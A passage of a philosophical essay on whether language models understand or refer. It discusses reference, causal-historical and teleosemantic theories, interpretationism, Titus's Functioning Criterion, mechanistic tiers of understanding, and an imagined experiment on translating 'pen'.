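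Søgaard's evidence is that researchers can match the vocabularies of different languages, or words and images, by comparing their structures. He argues that if models had learnt only relations among words, no one could extract a bilingual dictionary from two separate bodies of text, as researchers have done. But matching English to Spanish shows only that the two sets of words have a similar structure, and relations among words could be enough for that. His own earlier work also showed that such matching fails for some pairs of languages. Matches with images are better evidence because they involve more than text.

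Kim argues that independently trained models become similar because they reflect the same world. But a 2026 study that Kim cites found that much of the overall similarity disappeared after correcting for the size of the networks, although items close together in one model still tended to be close together in another. People also write the text, choose the photographs and decide what to call things in the training data, so similar models may reflect how people sort the world as much as the world itself.

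Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak from strong reference. Weak reference connects a model's states to some other representation of the world, such as images or a database, and strong reference connects them to the world itself. He claims empirical support only for the weak kind.

### Causes and functions

History could settle which of the two roads an internal state is about. People usually call a man James because someone gave him that name and others picked it up. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, among other philosophers, apply this idea to language models. A town's name appears in the training text because people used it for that town, so a model that continues to use the name might refer to the same town, whatever its internal map looks like.

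This makes reference very easy to obtain. A parrot that repeats "Paris" also got the word from people who used it to refer to Paris. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière set a stricter condition, on which an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. States acquire functions through selection, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. In a neural network, this selection happens through training.

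The difficulty is that ordinary training rewards predicting the right next token, so one could say that a state which tracks the coin in the box only has the function of predicting text about coins. Mollo and Millière think the case is clearer for models that are trained further on human judgments of their answers. If people reward answers for being true, training keeps states because they track the facts. A camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, so their reply differs from the robot reply. Its weakness is that people can also reward answers that merely sound true, and a state selected for that would have a different function.

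Søgaard objects that the view could treat two identical models differently. If a model is already so good that the extra training leaves every weight unchanged, only the trained copy would refer to things. He considers this absurd, but people who explain meaning by history have long accepted such results. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one but isn't money, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in presenting a similar theory by Fred Dretske. A defender could also say that no selection took place in Søgaard's example, because the training that is supposed to confer the function changed nothing.

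### Where the parties part

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions and adds his own as a sixth. He uses "inferential semantics" for relations between pieces of text, such as "she bought a car" implying "she bought a vehicle", and "referential semantics" for the relation between words and things.

| Position | Meaning as relations among words | Reference to things | Source of the reference |
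|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searle; Bender and Koller | No | No | None |
| 2. Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | No | None |
| 3. Søgaard's earlier papers | Yes | Yes | Resemblance to the world |
| 4. Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes | Links to other speakers |
| 5. Mollo and Millière | Yes | Only after human feedback | Links made by that feedback |
| 6. Søgaard | Yes | Yes | Resemblance and links to speakers |

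According to the sixth position, different words can refer in different ways. Colour words might get their reference mainly from structure, and proper names mainly from the people who used them. This fits the example of the towns, where structure distinguishes P from R and history picks out the road.

Søgaard suspects that people in the first position actually hold the second, because models are too small to have memorised all the inferences they make, and so it would be odd to deny that they have inferential semantics. Searle would hardly agree. The man in his Chinese room also produces correct inferences in Chinese that nobody wrote down explicitly, and Searle argues that this isn't yet meaning. People in the first two positions disagree less about what models do than about whether relations among symbols should be called "semantics".

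Even if Søgaard is right about content, that does not settle whether a language model understands. He allows that a database such as WordNet, which links English words by their meanings, can be a world model. A road map also refers to towns, but neither understands anything. A language model differs from both because it uses its own representations, while a database and a map need a reader to use them. But the chess program also uses its own representations, and it does not seem to understand anything.

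Searle came to think that understanding requires consciousness. In his later work, a state has meaning in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious, whereas words on paper have meaning only because readers give it to them. Daniel Dennett objected that this confuses having meaning with being aware of it. If Dennett is right, it proves little that the man in the Chinese room doesn't feel he understands. On Searle's view, no experiment on hidden states so far bears on understanding, because none tests for consciousness.

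### A representation without a practice

Another answer is that understanding lies in shared practices rather than inside the system. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that words have meaning through their use in shared activities such as asking, warning and joking, which he called language games. On this view, following the rule for addition takes more than writing numbers that fit the pattern, because it requires a setting in which others can correct you. Robert Brandom developed this into a theory of assertion. Someone who asserts that the box is in the playpen takes on a commitment, and others may ask for reasons and hold the speaker to what follows from the claim.

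Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that in a conversation with a language model, only the human takes part in the practice of giving reasons. On this view, people decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences of relying on it, and an output that no one takes up has no standing. A more capable model changes none of these conditions. Fenoglio calls a world model "a representation without a practice" and concludes that making it richer brings it no closer to meaning, because representations get their content from the practice, not the other way round.

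This challenges the reply from conceptual roles. Brandom also explains meaning through inference, but he means the inferences a speaker ought to accept, whereas a hidden state's role consists of the inferences the model actually makes. If a model reads "The inkstand was in the pen" and translates "pen" as a writing instrument, that is one of the inferences it makes, and calling it a mistake requires a standard beyond those inferences. Resemblance doesn't provide one either, because a mismatch between a map and a road doesn't by itself show which is at fault.

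A selected function does supply a standard. A heart that stops pumping has failed whether or not anyone assesses it. If training kept a state because it tracked where the coin was, then a state that represents the coin as being in the wrong box is wrong in a similar sense. Fenoglio could reply with an argument he makes about another type of system, that engineers, not the system, determine what counts as relevant. People do choose what training rewards, but the standard they set can apply when they aren't looking. A guide dog that leads its owner into traffic has made a mistake by its trainer's standard, even if the trainer never hears of it.

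Fenoglio also accepts that no behaviour could show that a system has joined the practice, because joining depends on its position among others who can challenge and sanction it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. If they did, a model could become a participant without any change to its weights. This is reasonable for responsibility, which a lawyer can gain by being appointed a judge, but strange for understanding, since no appointment can make someone understand Chinese. The argument therefore gives a good reason to think that an internal representation isn't enough for making a promise or vouching for a claim, but a weaker reason to think that a system without such a position can't grasp what a sentence says.

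The islander A is a hard case for this view. After the octopus cuts the cable, no one is left to correct her use of "coconut", but she surely still understands the word. Fenoglio could reply that she learnt it from people who did correct her. Developers also correct language models during training, but by adjusting weights, not by asking for reasons. The language-games argument works only if that difference matters for understanding as well as for responsibility. Fenoglio's three conditions concern who assesses an output and answers for it, and they don't explain why the difference should matter for understanding.

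## Whether understanding requires one, and how much to attribute

Philosophers who explain belief and meaning through interpretation also deny that understanding requires any particular internal state, but unlike Fenoglio, they set a test that a machine could pass by its behaviour. In the best-known version, Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance towards a chess computer means calculating what happens in its circuits. Taking the design stance means relying on what its program is meant to do. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, and working out its best move. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. He expects investigators to find internal representations that explain how such systems work, but he doesn't make them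 a condition for having beliefs.

Donald Davidson imagined someone interpreting a speaker without a dictionary. The interpreter works out what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes together, by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and consistent. Davidson thought such an interpreter could discover everything there is to meaning. But he doubted that typed conversation would be enough for this, because the interpreter has to see which things in the world prompt the speaker's sentences.

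One worry is that this turns beliefs into a convenient fiction. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, discuss Dennett's sketch of a consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although we can't do without talking about them. But Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, insists that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern. An example from his essay "True Believers", which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes in part, illustrates this. A Martian who knows all of physics could trace every particle involved in a commuter's drive home. An Earthling who overhears a phone call about bringing a guest to dinner can simply predict that a car with two people in it will arrive within the hour, a success that would look like a miracle to anyone without the intentional stance.

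Freeborn adopts Dennett's definition of a real pattern, on which a pattern in data is real if a finite description compresses the data better than a list would and also supports predictions clearly better than chance. Freeborn holds that a system understands only if it contains a model of such patterns, whereas an interpretationist only needs the pattern to be in the system's behaviour. The two views disagree about Block's table of all conversations. The description "it thinks the box is in the playpen" would predict the table's replies well, because sensible programmers wrote them. The table would therefore have beliefs by Dennett's test, but by Freeborn's it would have no understanding, because it compresses nothing.

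The intentional stance can also fail. GPT-3.5 often changed its answers about Olympic medallists when the question was reworded, so attributing to it a definite belief about who won would not have predicted its answers well. An interpretationist has more reason to worry about such results than someone who finds the right answer inside the model and concludes that the model merely failed to retrieve it.

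*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defends an extreme version of the view, claiming that examining a system's internal state provides no useful information beyond its observed competence in answering questions. But nobody can test a system on every question. Once researchers had found GPT-2's rule for choosing between two names, they could predict new questions that it would get wrong. Knowing a mechanism is therefore useful even to someone who defines understanding as competence.

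### What has to explain the behaviour

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, sets a stricter requirement, the Functioning Criterion. A system that understands must have states with meaning, and the relations between those meanings must causally explain how the states change and what the system does. Sensible output may have a simpler explanation, which Titus calls the Statistical Hypothesis and prefers wherever it is sufficient. Because people use language meaningfully, the positions of words in text correlate strongly with what the words mean, so a system that tracks only these positions will produce text that looks meaningful.

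In a psychology experiment, people read that Linda studied philosophy, cares about social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found the same preference in three systems that represent words as vectors learnt from nearby words. He averaged the word vectors for the description and for each answer, and measured which answer was closer to the description. Titus points out that the systems could reproduce this characteristic human error without representing what it is to be a feminist, because it only requires descriptions like Linda's to occur near the word "feminist".

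Like Grzankowski, Titus thinks that good answers are weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person. Altering a model's internal states could supply the missing evidence, but Titus sets two conditions. The results must favour an explanation based on meaning over one based on word statistics. The states must also come from general training on text, since a model trained on labelled examples of one semantic distinction will naturally detect that distinction. A 2021 study of BERT met the first condition only partly and did not meet the second. When Titus submitted the paper in 2023, nobody had published a causal analysis of ChatGPT.

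Othello-GPT comes close to meeting both conditions, although it represents board states rather than the meanings of sentences. It was trained only to predict moves, and its predictions changed accordingly when researchers edited its internal representation of the board.

For language, the best candidates are the replacement of "spider" with "ant", which changed the number of legs in the answer, and the patches that made a model write *moulin*. A defender of the Statistical Hypothesis could reply that "ant" often occurs near "six legs", and that *molino* and *moulin* occur in similar contexts. But the statistics would then have to operate through an internal state for an animal the text never names, or through one that several languages share, so the statistical explanation is no longer obviously simpler. A better test would change the situation the model represents without changing the words.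 For example, an investigator could make a model represent Little John's box as smaller than an ink cartridge. If the model then translated "pen" into Italian as *penna* instead of *recinto*, the neighbouring words could not explain the change.

Titus's criterion also requires meaning to drive the system typically, not just occasionally. Swapping the unspoken step in two-step questions often failed to produce the predicted answer. We can reasonably conclude that some models now meet the criterion for some content in some tasks, but not that they meet it in general.

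### Three kinds of understanding

Partial results fit better with accounts that divide understanding into kinds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2026) proposes three tiers of understanding and connects each to a type of mechanism.

The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the different ways something can appear. The mechanism is a feature, which they describe as a direction in the space of hidden states. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges in general. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic,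 even naming it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features according to the facts. Fixed facts seem to depend mainly on the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. The weights in that part can turn the direction for the bridge into a vector that also points towards "in San Francisco". Facts that change require a representation that the model updates as it processes its input, such as one of the Othello board.

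Principled understanding is the highest level, in which a model replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. It does this with a circuit, a group of components that carry out a general procedure. The main example is the small transformer that learnt to do addition in which sums wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. It trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of the rest right too.

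The network had learnt to treat numbers as rotations. To add a and b, it scores each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where k is the number of times the rotation goes round the circle as the number runs from 0 to 113. The right answer scores 1 at every k. With k = 1 alone, 12 would score 0.998 in the example, which is too close to the score for 13 to be reliable. With k = 50, 12 scores −0.94, but 65 and 74 now score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies leaves 13 as the clear winner, and the network used five. The researchers confirmed that it relied on this circuit by disabling the circuit and, separately, everything else.

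Large models seldom rely on a single procedure like this. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" activate one pathway that makes sports in general more likely answers, while the name activates another that makes basketball more likely. In logic problems, a model can have a circuit that correctly follows an argument's form and still reject a valid argument because other mechanisms respond to its implausible content. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that machine understanding is real but unlike ours. People need simple principles because they can keep only a few things in mind, whereas a model can use thousands of special rules.

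This defence works for concepts and facts, since a model can represent Jordan's sport by two routes as well as by one. It works less well for principles. Beckmann and Queloz define principled understanding as replacing many facts with one rule, so a large collection of special rules is evidence that a model has not reached that tier, however good its answers are.

### Tracking the dominoes without knowing why

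Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system can also have an accurate world model without representing why things happen. Their first example is a computer that Douglas Hofstadter imagined building from dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, one places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. Dominoes fall along one path if the network finds a divisor and along another if it finds none.

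Suppose someone asks why a domino on the divisor path never falls. An observer who tracks every domino can answer that its neighbours didn't fall either, and trace this back to the start. The better answer is that 641 is prime, but a record of which dominoes stood and which fell doesn't contain that fact.

Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. Many mathematicians can easily check Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares, but struggle to understand it because they can't see why anyone would take those steps. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture this perfectly without knowing that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that this person doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem.

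Gupta and Pruthi reject the obvious reply, which is to add "641 is prime" to the world model as another state. They argue that if a state can contain anything, no failure of understanding could count against the theory. This is a fair objection to world models as a general theory of understanding, but not to a particular finding, because an experiment can establish whether a given network represents primality and whether altering that state changes its answers. The Statistical Hypothesis has the same weakness if every regularity a model can learn from text counts as a statistic.

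Gupta and Pruthi's argument shows that translation may require little understanding, though they don't claim that AI systems can't understand. A model that represents the box as being in a playpen can translate the story correctly without representing why the box couldn't be in a fountain pen.

### Using a map and making one

Wu assumes that a system's representation can be as rich as one likes, and asks which other abilities follow from having it. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for searching it. Each could tell whether two places are connected and find the shortest route between them, including routes nobody has asked about before.

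Each system then receives reports about different surroundings, with the same six place names but different passages between them. The reports cover all 15 possible connections. One system draws a new map from them, while the other keeps its old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference, because both systems would have answered every one identically. Using one representation perfectly therefore doesn't prove that a system could acquire another.

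Knowing the mechanism can also justify giving a system more credit than its test results alone would. If an investigator knows that the map is accurate and can prove that the search procedure always finds the shortest route, they can trust answers they have never checked.

Wu also distinguishes between learning from a full description and learning from observations. In the invented language where "zix-kol" means a red circle, a model might translate correctly once the prompt explains the words, but be unable to work out their meanings from example sentences. Translating correctly from the explanation still counts as learning something new, but it doesn't show that the model could have discovered the meanings itself.

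These imagined systems show that one ability doesn't guarantee another, but they don't show that any real model lacks either. Wu accepts that models can learn rules from examples in a prompt. Some successful systems for ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, use a model to propose programs and other software to test them. Wu credits this success to the whole system, not to the model alone.

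### What each finding supports

Wu pairs each achievement with what it justifies attributing and what remains to be shown. The evidence about meaning in language models can be arranged in the same way:

| Finding | What one may attribute | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers across wordings and languages | A stable ability in the subjects tested, if agreement exceeds what separate models would show | Any particular internal representation, or a shared store of knowledge |
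| Content that a probe can decode | Information in an easily extracted form, if the probe beats an untrained network and the words alone | Use of that information by the model |
| Content shared across languages | A common component for translations, if it also changes when the meaning does | Independence from an English pivot, and use in producing the output |
| Content that changes the output when altered | Use of that content in the task tested, if the change fits the content and word statistics don't explain it as well | Use in other tasks, typical use in ordinary texts, and the ability to learn new content |
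| Content available for report and inference | Flexible use across the questions tested | Accurate explanations of the model's own processing, a grasp of why, and consciousness |

The rows are not successive levels. A model can use content to translate without being able to report it. After an edit, Sonnet 4.5 named a different language but continued to write fluent Spanish.

### Judging an imagined translator

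Suppose that a system translates children's stories from English into Italian and French, and nearly always chooses the right word for "pen". Investigators obtain these results:

1. In 1,000 new stories, its Italian and French translations choose the same sense of "pen" 97% of the time. When the investigators change only the sizes of the objects, it switches sense correctly in 94% of cases.
2. A linear probe at the word "pen" identifies the sense in 95% of new stories. It reaches 55% on an untrained copy of the network, and a similar probe given only the neighbouring words reaches 65%.
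3. The same probe, without further training, is 90% accurate on Italian and French sentences about playpens and writing pens.
4. When the investigators reverse the sense along the probe's direction, the Italian noun changes from *recinto* to *penna* in 85% of translations. The French noun changes as often, and the rest of the sentence stays the same.
5. They make the same edit and ask whether Little John could climb into the pen. The system still answers yes in 96% of cases where yes was its original answer.

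The first result justifies saying that the system can use size to choose a sense, but separate mechanisms for Italian and French could produce the same result. The second shows that the hidden states carry the sense in an accessible form, and the third shows that this form is similar in all three languages. The third result doesn't rule out an English pivot, because English also has the word "playpen". The fourth justifies saying that the system uses this content to translate. The fifth doesn't support the claim that the same content is available for inference. The system evidently answers the question about climbing in some other way.

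An interpretationist would probably say that the system understands the sentence, because we can predict both its translations and its answer about climbing in by supposing that it takes the pen to be an enclosure. The probe and the edits help explain why these predictions succeed, but this verdict doesn't depend on them. The edited system is harder to interpret, since it translates "pen" as a writing instrument but still says that a child could climb in. The interpretationist can attribute this to tampering. But if unedited stories often produced the same combination, the interpretation would fail.

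A mechanist who accepts Titus's requirement would withhold judgment after the first result and, after the fourth, grant that the system uses "pen" meaningfully in translation. The tests with altered sizes make it unlikely that the system relies only on neighbouring words. After the fifth result, the mechanist would not attribute to the system a single representation of the enclosure that serves both tasks. However, the edit may, for example, have missed a second copy of the information, so the investigators should repeat it at every position. Beckmann and Queloz would have less trouble with two separate mechanisms, since they expect models to work this way.

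The two judges would disagree most about a second translator that gave the same outputs in ordinary use but chose each noun from a large collection of stored phrases. The interpretationist would have no reason to judge it differently from the first, while the mechanist would deny that it used the sense of "pen". The mechanist could also suggest testing both translators on stories that no stored phrase covers. If the second translator failed, the interpretationist would have to lower its mark too.
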